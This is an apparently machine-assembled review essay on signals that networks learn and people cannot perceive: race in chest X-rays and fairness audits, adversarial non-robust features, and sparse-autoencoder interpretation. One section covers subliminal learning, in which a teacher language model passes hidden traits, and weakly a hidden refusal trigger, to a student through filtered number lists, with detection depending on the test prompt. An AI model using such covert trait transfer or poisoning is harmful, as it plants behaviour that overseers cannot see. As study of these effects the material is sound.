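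No single region of the image was essential either. Gichoya and colleagues divided the images into a three-by-three grid and found that removing any one square made little difference to how well the model identified race. In most cases, the model did almost as well with one square alone as with the whole image. An expert therefore couldn't circle the place to look, as one did for Biederman in the chick photographs.

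The researchers trained new networks for many of these tests, and each network may have found a different cue, so the results don't establish that a single subtle pattern runs through the whole image. Race could be easy to predict from many partial images because there are many separate clues, some of which people might be able to see.

### Three radiologists and 480 images

Gichoya and colleagues did not test any human readers. They report a widespread but "tacit" belief among radiologists that recognising race from medical images is almost impossible. Others have stated this belief as fact. Lab Manager quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Gichoya's co-authors, as saying that radiologists "cannot detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray". Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, more carefully write only that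 radiologists have no training in the task and no proven ability to do it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did test people in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They gave 480 chest X-rays to three board-certified radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. For every image, the radiologists chose a sex, an age band and one of four racial categories (Asian, Black, white or other). Yang, Liu and colleagues had selected equal numbers from each group but did not tell the radiologists this.

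The radiologists did fairly well on sex and much worse on age. On race, the article describes them as "marginally better than random guess". It plots their AUCs in a chart but gives no exact figures in the text. If a quarter of the images came from each racial category, someone picking categories evenly at random could get an AUC from about 0.46 to 0.54 for Black patients, so the radiologists' marginal advantage may be due to chance.

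The comparison was with CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, without race labels. Yang and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict race from its internal features. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients.

The comparison slightly favours the model, because a classifier gives each image a graded score while the radiologists had to give one answer. Under the assumptions used earlier for the mammogram results, a classifier with an AUC of 0.78 would score about 0.71 if it also had to answer yes or no, which is still well above guessing.

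Radiologists have now tried to identify self-reported race from X-rays and failed, but there were only three of them, and it was their first attempt. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave them no practice. Delavari's eye doctors were also guessing before their 15-minute lesson. None of these studies gave radiologists a few hundred labelled X-rays with immediate correction and then tested them on new ones, so we know only that radiologists cannot see the pattern without training.

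Training may not achieve much, because Delavari's learners had descriptions to work from and nobody has a comparable list for race. The filtered images are also discouraging, but they show only that networks can predict race without visible anatomy. An ordinary X-ray might still contain something a person could learn to notice.

### Explanations that cover part of it

Some of the signal may come from how hospitals take X-rays. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings affect race prediction, and that compensating for them reduces a bias in diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite this study for the claim that view position is a major contributor. View position is the direction the rays pass through the chest, either back to front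 or front to back, and it often depends on whether the patient is well enough to stand. If patients of one race are more often X-rayed in bed, a network can learn something about race from the view.

Sutariya and Petersen do not say what share of the signal this explains, but other studies suggest some limits. Gichoya's networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. Burns and colleagues used a single model of scanner and held its voltage and exposure fixed, and their network's AUC stayed at 0.99. They did not fix view position, so it could still matter a good deal.

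Burns and colleagues were mainly interested in brightness. They calculated the percentage of pixels in each X-ray that had each shade of grey, and gave their programs only these 255 percentages. Shuffling an image's pixels would leave the percentages unchanged. Using almost 300,000 images, their best program reached a reported AUC of 0.77 at telling Black patients from all others.

That figure may be a mistake. The paper reports an accuracy of 68.5% for the same program, but only about a quarter of the patients were Black, so answering "not Black" every time would have been right about 75% of the time. The other programs trained on the full data had accuracies of 75% to 77% and AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70. If somebody swapped the two numbers, the true AUC is about 0.69. Either way, brightness carries some information about race. Burns and colleagues point out that brightness also reflects body build,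 and that they do not know whether networks trained on whole images use it.

The results for heart ultrasound were very different. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Stanford patients and tested it at another hospital, where its AUCs for race were only 0.63 to 0.71. They then varied how closely race was correlated with sex among the training patients. At the extreme, all white patients were men and all other patients were women. The network's AUC for "race" then approached 0.84, about what a network achieves for sex, presumably because it had learned to detect sex instead. Across these experiments and similar ones with age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

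This result shows how a network can appear to recognise race without having learned anything specific to it. Duffy and colleagues suspect that real data contain many weaker links of the same kind, but they do not claim that their result extends to X-rays. Age and sex also cannot explain the performance of a network that recognises race equally well within each age group and each sex.

| Information used to predict race | AUC from that information alone | AUC from the images |
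|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index, chest X-rays | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Recorded diseases, chest X-rays | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Breast density and age, mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and build, chest X-rays | 0.65 | above 0.95 |
| Counts of grey shades, chest X-rays | 0.69 or 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Other illnesses, heart ultrasound | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

In heart ultrasound, a patient's other illnesses predict race about as well as the images do, so there may be little left to explain. In chest X-rays, every known explanation leaves much of the predictive accuracy unaccounted for. The effects of these explanations cannot be added together because they overlap. A patient's build affects the brightness of the image, and disease affects which view a technician takes.

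Researchers have also started to automate the search for descriptions. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. Its developers trained a network to predict race, then used the system to compare the X-rays the network most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian. They conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. As with the retinal features, though, the network may not use the differences that the system finds.

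### Checking for harm without seeing the pattern

Race prediction becomes a medical problem if a network meant to diagnose disease also uses race. Researchers could investigate whether a network does this without seeing the pattern, because they had hospital records of each patient's race.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They then froze each network's internal features and trained a second, simple classifier to predict race from them. If the second classifier succeeds, the features contain information about race, though the network may not use it.

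The next step was to compare mistakes. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy, which is dangerous because the patient then gets no treatment. The study found that diagnostic networks did this more often to Black patients. To measure the gap for a disease, researchers take the patients who have it and subtract one group's rate of missed cases from the other's:

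gap = missed cases ÷ all cases (Black patients) − missed cases ÷ all cases (white patients)

In the 2024 study, networks whose features revealed more about a patient's race, sex or age also tended to have larger gaps. For race and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71, so about half of the variation in the gap was associated with how much the features revealed about race. For age and the judgement that an X-ray was normal, the correlation was 0.82. This fits the suspicion that networks use such information as a shortcut, but some training methods may increase both measures for another reason.

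On 666 X-rays that radiologists had also diagnosed, the 2025 study found larger gaps between patient groups for CheXzero than for the radiologists, including between Black and white patients. The article reports a p-value with 92 zeros after the decimal point for the racial gap in detecting one heart abnormality. Black patients make up only about 5% of the full collection, so if the test set was similar, it contained about 36 of them. No difference between so few patients could justify such a small p-value. The researchers probably calculated it from their 1,000 random resamplings of the data, as if each were new evidence.

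### Fair in one hospital

Some training methods can narrow the gaps. One kind gives more weight to the group with the worst results, and another penalises a network if a second network can tell a patient's group from the first network's features. In the 2024 study, both kinds closed gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. However, the reliability of the risk estimates tended to differ more between groups in the fairer networks.

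The improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of them, the networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness at the original hospital had only a weak positive relationship with fairness elsewhere. One network wrongly labelled X-rays as normal at almost the same rate for men and women at the hospital where it was trained, but at another hospital this error rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

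An overseer who wants a network to remain fair on data from elsewhere therefore can't just choose the one with the smallest gap on the original data. On average, Yang and colleagues got fairer results elsewhere by choosing networks whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. This helps an overseer who cannot see the pattern, because a probe can measure how much of that information the features contain even if nobody knows how they encode it.

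The method requires records of patients' race, so the researchers could check for racial gaps in only two of the study's six chest X-ray collections. A hospital that does not record race cannot make the comparison. Yang and colleagues also note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such systems at outside hospitals. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own patients if they have enough data.

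### Changing the picture

Another approach is to remove some of the information from the X-rays before giving them to the network. *Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, found that randomly altering the training images made race harder to detect and diagnosis fairer. Sutariya and Petersen tried three fixed changes. They blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropped the image to a box containing the lungs, or evened out the contrast in small tiles. They trained the diagnostic networks on 34,400 X-rays from one hospital and tested them on 51,627 from another.

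| Change to the X-ray | Race AUC from the network's features | Diagnostic AUC | Average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything but the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to predict at the second hospital and hardly affected diagnosis. At the first hospital, race was as easy to predict after cropping as before, and the difference between racial groups rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035.

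The results in the last column weaken the case for using a probe to measure unfairness. Blacking out the background removed the most information about race but did not narrow the difference between groups, while evening out the contrast removed none and did narrow it. An overseer who had measured only the race AUC would therefore have chosen the wrong method. However, the changes are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so they cannot overturn the correlations in the 2024 study.

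### Whether the diagnostic networks use race at all

The race AUCs in this table are also far lower than the 0.97 that Gichoya's networks reached. Those networks were trained to recognise race and did so almost perfectly, whereas the features of Sutariya and Petersen's diagnostic networks revealed comparatively little about race. Sutariya and Petersen had taken several precautions, such as using only frontal views, and warn that networks trained with less care may behave differently.

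In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used 127,118 X-rays to look for racial differences in the features of a foundation model, which is trained to serve many purposes, and an ordinary diagnostic network. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary of this and a related study by Glocker's team, the differences were small after accounting for other factors, and larger in the foundation model.

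The most important comparison in that work was with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. A probe could predict race from its features about as well as from those of networks trained to diagnose a disease. The ImageNet network had not been trained on a medical task, so it could not have learned to use race as a shortcut for diagnosis. A probe's success therefore does not show that a diagnostic network has learned to do so. Glocker's team also found that gaps in diagnosis between racial groups tended to disappear once they accounted for the groups' differences in age, sex and disease.

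This is good evidence against the simple explanation that networks misdiagnose Black patients because they detect race. Missing more disease in Black patients is still harmful, even if it happens because they differ in age from the white patients in the data. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since removing racial information would not help if age is the problem.

### One patient's X-ray

Suppose a network misses fluid around the lungs in 250 of 1,000 Black patients who have it and in 200 of 1,000 white patients who have it. If information about race caused the whole gap and only made the network's answers worse, it would account for 50 of the 250 missed cases. An auditor looking at one of those 250 X-rays could estimate a one-in-five chance that race had affected the reading, but could not improve on that estimate by examining the image.

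Even the one-in-five figure depends on the generous assumption that information about race only causes the network to miss cases. If it also causes the network to catch others, it could affect many more than 50 patients. Race could change the outcome for people in both groups even if the groups had identical error rates.

Auditing a language model is easier in this respect, because the auditor can write the patient's race into the case. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave three models the same 286 cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex. If the diagnosis changes with the stated race, and repeated runs rule out chance, the auditor has found an effect of stated race in that case.

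Nobody can do this with an X-ray, because nobody knows what to change. Even if an image generator produced a version of a patient's X-ray that a race-predicting network labelled differently, a radiologist could not tell whether the generator had changed only what goes with race or had also added a faint sign of disease. For now, a radiologist can reread the X-ray and look for the fluid. That may correct the diagnosis, but the patient still won't know whether race contributed to the mistake.

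## Image noise and number lists that teach models something people cannot find

Nobody could isolate the pattern in X-rays that reveals a patient's race. Researchers have come closer with ordinary photographs, where they can make a network learn from patterns that people don't see. Others have found that lists of numbers written by one language model can give a second model trained on them a preference for owls. People see nothing relevant in either the photographs or the lists, but for different reasons.

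### Patterns that a faint change can reverse

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a network err. A change that looks like noise can make a network classify a photograph of a bear as a truck. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such changes can work because networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but are easy to reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features.

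A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

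A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. For example, a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. A feature could be the sum of half of these values, chosen in a scattered pattern, minus the sum of the other half. If cats score 1,000 points higher than dogs on average, the difference is about a third of a brightness level per value, on a scale of 256, which nobody would notice. If scores also vary little within each species, the feature predicts the label well. But an adversary who shifts every value by one level in the direction that lowers the score takes 3,072 points off a cat's score, which leaves it far below a typical dog's.

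Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so a feature like this is as good to the network as ears or a tail.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone. They gave each training photograph a new label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and altered the picture very slightly until a normally trained network assigned it that label. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with their new labels, which look like mistakes to a person, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

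The new labels were random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog a "cat".

| Pictures used for training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels following a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

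CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give about 10%. The last row has the lowest scores but is the best evidence. With random labels, the alterations may have added faint visible traces of a cat to some pictures, which could account for a small part of the accuracy. With the fixed rule, a network that relied on visible content would learn to call dogs "cats" and would then misclassify ordinary photographs of dogs.

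A person who studied the fixed-rule pictures would make this mistake. Every picture labelled "cat" would show a dog, so they would reasonably conclude that "cat" means dog. They would even pass a recognition test made of new pictures from the same set. Only unaltered photographs would expose the error. The person would get all of those wrong, while the network got 44% right.

### What later work changed

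The first network had seen correct labels and was passing on what it knew, but its knowledge of cats could reach the new network only through the alterations, where people can't see it. Networks of other designs can use the alterations too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five differently designed networks on the fixed-rule pictures. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often alterations made for the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that design.

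Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* that other researchers replicated and extended the experiments. Some later work limits how much non-robust features can explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, interference between features that overlap because networks represent more features than they have neurons. An attacker can disturb the network's representation of a cat by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it, which would explain why the changes look like noise. Interference may well cause many adversarial examples, but it is less clear how it alone would teach a new network to recognise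 ordinary cats.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) present a more direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under several methods of training, not only when a network learns from labels. They made one set of pictures with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. For each set, they divided a network's accuracy after training on that set by its accuracy after training on natural pictures.

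| Training method, Tiny-ImageNet pictures | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Matching different versions of the same picture | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Removing noise from pictures | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method rather than real features of the images. But their comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because they extracted the features from networks that learned from labels. A method that doesn't use labels is less likely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The results show that the other methods make little use of these patterns, but not that the patterns are unreal.

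### Guessing what the network saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess how a network would label images that are supposedly meaningless to humans. Most of their experiments used "fooling images", which are abstract shapes or television-like static that a network confidently classifies as an object. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with the network's label and one random alternative. They chose the network's label 74% of the time.

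For the later experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people did better than chance, which made the agreement between people and the network look very strong. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network.

| Task | People counted as agreeing with the network | Average agreement | Chance |
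|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels at once | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Matching a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |

In the test with 48 labels, anyone who matched the network on at least two images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. About 45% of people would count as agreeing if they chose labels without seeing the images. None of the 335 people who took the two versions of this test matched the network on even half of the images.

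Dujmović and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They used ten images, including a fluorescent orange curve that a network labels a volcano. When the other options were random, people chose the network's label 50% of the time. When the other options also suited the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With new static images that the researchers generated, people did no better than chance on any image.

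People mostly seem to notice something ordinary, such as a colour, and rule out labels that don't fit. The network was more than 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels, so it must have been using more than that.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

We can infer little from these results about the faint alterations that Ilyas and colleagues used, because fooling images are not photographs. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested much more similar alterations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw photographs that the researchers had altered to make networks mistake one class for another, such as a dog for a cat. People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than when the same alteration was upside down. However, the changes were fairly large,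 up to 32 brightness levels, and may have hidden parts of the picture that people needed.

Three further experiments used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and gave people unlimited time. In the most informative one, 389 people saw pairs of nearly identical pictures made from the same photograph. Each picture pushed networks towards a different wrong class. For example, people might have to say which version of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat.

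People's choices shifted when the researchers asked about the other class, so they were not simply choosing the sharper or more distorted picture, which would have been the same one whatever the question. Averaged over all sizes of change, people agreed with the networks' choice about 55% to 57% of the time. For the smallest changes the figure was 52%, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the alterations.

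A bias of two percentage points can be real and still be useless as recognition. To have an 80% chance of telling such a person from a guesser, at the usual 5% standard of significance, a tester would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

judgements. On the 40-case recognition test, the person would average 20.8 right answers instead of 20. Asking many people about each picture could help if they all leaned the right way, but some pictures may produce no bias or the opposite one. Across pictures, the correlation between people's bias and a network's was only 0.13 to 0.29.

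It is also unclear whether people respond to the same thing as the network. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people preferred alterations from a type of network that tends to alter images along the edges of objects. People might learn to see and describe a slightly altered outline, unlike a pattern scattered over thousands of pixels. But as in the test of radiologists, nobody first trained these people with corrected examples.

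### An artefact or a real pattern

Non-robust features could be real patterns in the world that humans cannot perceive. Many birds, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in each other's plumage that people, who have three kinds, miss. But the features could also be artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the way an instrument interacts with the world, such as lens flare in a photograph.

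An artefact can still be informative. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener may think the horn itself has changed, but one who knows the cause can use the drop to estimate the train's speed. A network's accuracy on new photographs therefore doesn't show whether it relies on real patterns or on artefacts.

If the patterns are real, an overseer who forbids the network to use them may make it less accurate, and an explanation that mentions only ears and tails leaves out part of the reason for the network's answer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on such features. If the patterns are artefacts, the overseer needs to know what produces them, because they may disappear or mislead when the camera or the training method changes.

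One way to investigate is to train several networks differently and see which patterns appear every time. The evidence so far is mixed, because the patterns carry over between network designs but the training methods Li and colleagues tried make little use of them.

An overseer could also try to avoid the question by restricting networks to features people can see. Ilyas and colleagues built training pictures from the features of a network that already resisted small alterations to pictures. A new network trained on those pictures also resisted such alterations. Li and colleagues found that this resistance was limited under a stronger attack and hardly appeared with other training methods.

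### Lists written by a model that loves owls

The lists of numbers involve a familiar concept, a preference for owls. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model with this preference can pass it on to another model through lists of numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

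Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and think about it all the time. They then asked it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and kept only the answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. Next, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers without showing it the instruction. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions like "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. Students of a teacher told to love cats sometimes answered "cat", or gave replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

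Training on number lists might change a model's favourite animal for some unrelated reason. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) therefore includes a control student, which trains on lists that the same model generated without the instruction. The study also extends the procedure to favourite actors and politicians, and to continuations of chess games instead of numbers.

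The filter removes every mention of the animal, so a reader cannot find the trait by looking for a hidden word. The number lists from an owl-loving teacher model may still differ statistically from those of an ordinary one. The puzzle is why those differences would make another model prefer owls.

### Why the starting point matters

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) summarises a mathematical result that explains part of this. If the student and teacher start with the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher. Closeness is measured by the teacher's loss, the number its training was meant to reduce.

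The reason takes only a few lines if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let L be the teacher's loss and ∇L its gradient, which shows how L changes with each weight. The teacher takes a small step d = −ε∇L to reduce the loss. On some input, perhaps a list of numbers, this changes its outputs by about Jd, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that starts from the same weights and imitates the new outputs takes a step s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of its learning steps. The effect on the teacher's loss is

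∇L·s = −(η/ε) |Jd|² ≤ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's loss on the teacher's task falls or stays the same, even if the input is unrelated to that task.

A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both weights start at 0. The model outputs the number a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher raises its b to 0.1, so it outputs 0.1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is then trained only on that number. Training splits the correction equally between the two weights, since both affect the output, raising each to 0.05. The student now outputs 0.1 too, and its preference for owls is 0.05, half the teacher's.

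A model that outputs a − b and is trained on the same number reaches 0.1 with a = 0.05 and b = −0.05, so its preference for owls falls. Even a careful reader could not work out this effect from the number 0.1 alone, because it depends on how the learner's weights connect numbers with owls.

If weight a controls a fondness for cats, the first student has also picked up some of that fondness, and a cat-loving teacher would have written the same 0.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found something similar in real models. It compared 30 colour preferences and found that students also acquire preferences related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own preference.

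The mathematical result covers only a small training step, and it would hold even if the student did not move at all. It also assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights, whereas in many experiments the teacher only receives an instruction. The result therefore helps explain the effect but does not predict its size.

### What the follow-ups explain

Several studies have looked for the signal in the lists. One proposal is that models link certain numbers with certain animals, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that such a link can mean several things. For instance, an animal and a number may become more or less likely together in the model's answers even if the internal state associated with one does not control the other.

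Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues located the signal more exactly by looking for "divergent tokens", the places in a list where teacher and student would predict different continuations. When they excluded these places from training, the effect disappeared. A program with access to both models can therefore find where the signal is, even though a person reading the numbers has no reason to look there.

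*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes what the student learns as a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding such a direction while a model is running, which is called steering, can make it express a trait. Traits that steering could not induce, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, also failed to pass through training data. Across traits, the correlation between success with steering and success through training data was 0.75. The direction also helps explain the role of the teacher's instructions, because adding it makes the teacher's lists easier for the same model to predict, so a student trained to predict those lists can improve by shifting in that direction.

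Nief and colleagues connect the effect to a common way of training models cheaply. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a compressed correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two small tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. In one series of experiments with a teacher model that favoured wolves, students mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights without the rank limit.

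They suggest that at some ranks the easiest way to imitate the teacher's numbers is to adopt its bias. A student with more freedom can presumably match the numbers directly. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the training method, but calling it an "artefact" in every case may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

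### A pattern for one kind of reader

If the lists carry a trait only because of the learner's weights, they should teach much less to a different model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found substantially weaker transfer between models than within one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the clearest figures, from two students trained on the same million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student based on Llama, a different company's model, did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

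Even a few percent shows that this kind of transfer doesn't strictly need a shared starting point, though having one greatly strengthens it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also found that students improved on a test of science questions after training on number lists from a teacher that had trained on the test. Some students were smaller than their teacher, so they could not have started with identical weights, though models from the same family may resemble one another in other ways. A hidden trigger that makes a model refuse requests passed only weakly through the teacher's written output.

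The pattern in an X-ray predicts something that hospitals recorded independently of any network, and networks trained at different hospitals can find it, even if people lack the eyesight or training to do so. The number lists, by contrast, predict nothing about owls outside the models. They are connected with owls mainly through the weights of the teacher and of models like it.

If a trainer who knew where the lists came from corrected each guess, a person might still learn to tell an owl-loving teacher's lists from an ordinary teacher's, since the two sometimes choose different numbers. The person could then recognise the source, but would not know from this that it loves owls, or what the lists would do to a particular student. More practice would not help, because the lists alone do not contain that information.

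Somebody who wants to know what a set of lists teaches can train a model on it and question the model, but the answer may depend on how they ask. Nief and colleagues trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's lists under one system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, and tested them under others. One prompt told the model that it was Qwen, another that it was ChatGPT, and the third was empty. At rank 8, the students mentioned wolves in the following shares of their answers:

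| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student in the bottom row mentions wolves in almost every answer with its training prompt, but in fewer than one in a hundred when told it is Qwen. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would conclude that the number lists had taught it nothing about wolves.

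## Network features explained by the inputs that activate them most

Researchers can measure how active an internal part of a network is on any input, but they don't know what the part stands for. In most of the cases so far, they began with something they could name, such as a patient's sex or a love of owls, and looked for the pattern behind it. Here they have the pattern and need to find out what it represents. They usually run the network on a large collection of images or texts and look at the ones that activate the part most strongly. If the top twenty images all show dogs' faces, the part probably detects dogs' faces.

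The part may be a unit of the network itself, such as a single neuron. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, however, so many researchers now study features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal state x from a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with most of the z's equal to 0

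Each direction is a feature, and its z is its activation on that input. According to the primer in *Position* (2025), the list can contain more directions than x has entries. One version of the training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where x̂ is the rebuilt state and λ sets how strongly the second term pushes activations towards zero. This rewards an accurate copy made from few features, but nothing in it requires a feature to mean anything to people.

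A sparse autoencoder can yield thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to guess what each one represents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two main systems. In OpenAI's, from 2023, one model describes a feature from its examples, and GPT-4 then predicts the feature's activations from the description. EleutherAI's costs about 150 times less, partly because it predicts only whether a text activates the feature at all. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a shorter procedure, in which GPT-4o takes the strongest examples for each of 100 features and returns a description and an interpretability score. The developers checked its answers against human annotators, but the score is based on the same examples as the description, so it doesn't test recognition, which requires fresh cases.

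### Choosing the image a unit prefers

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could use example photographs to predict what would activate a unit in Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each unit was a channel, which is a filter applied across the whole image. Participants saw the nine photographs that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, would activate it strongly, and immediately learned whether they were right.

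Other trials used synthetic images instead of the example photographs. A program makes each image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Many researchers expected these images to be more informative than photographs because they should contain only what the unit responds to. A photograph of a dog's eyes, for example, usually shows the rest of the dog too.

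The ten participants chose correctly more often with photographs (92%) than with synthetic images (82%), and did little better than guessing with no examples. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts on neural networks did no better than other people. Showing more examples helped, and so did including weakly activating ones. With a single strongly activating photograph, people got 73% right.

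This test measures recognition rather than naming. Participants chose an image and rated their confidence, so someone with only a hunch could score as well as someone with an exact description in mind. Four participants said they trusted their first gut feeling about the synthetic images more than later reflection. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had picked the right image, and could not say how they had done it. That hints at recognition without words, but the researchers did not test whether participants could describe what they were looking for.

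In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can tell which part of an image activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a different square patch covered. People had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without examples, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have scored 63%. So people who can tell which photographs activate a unit may have little idea what in the photograph is responsible.

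### Larger networks, harder images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

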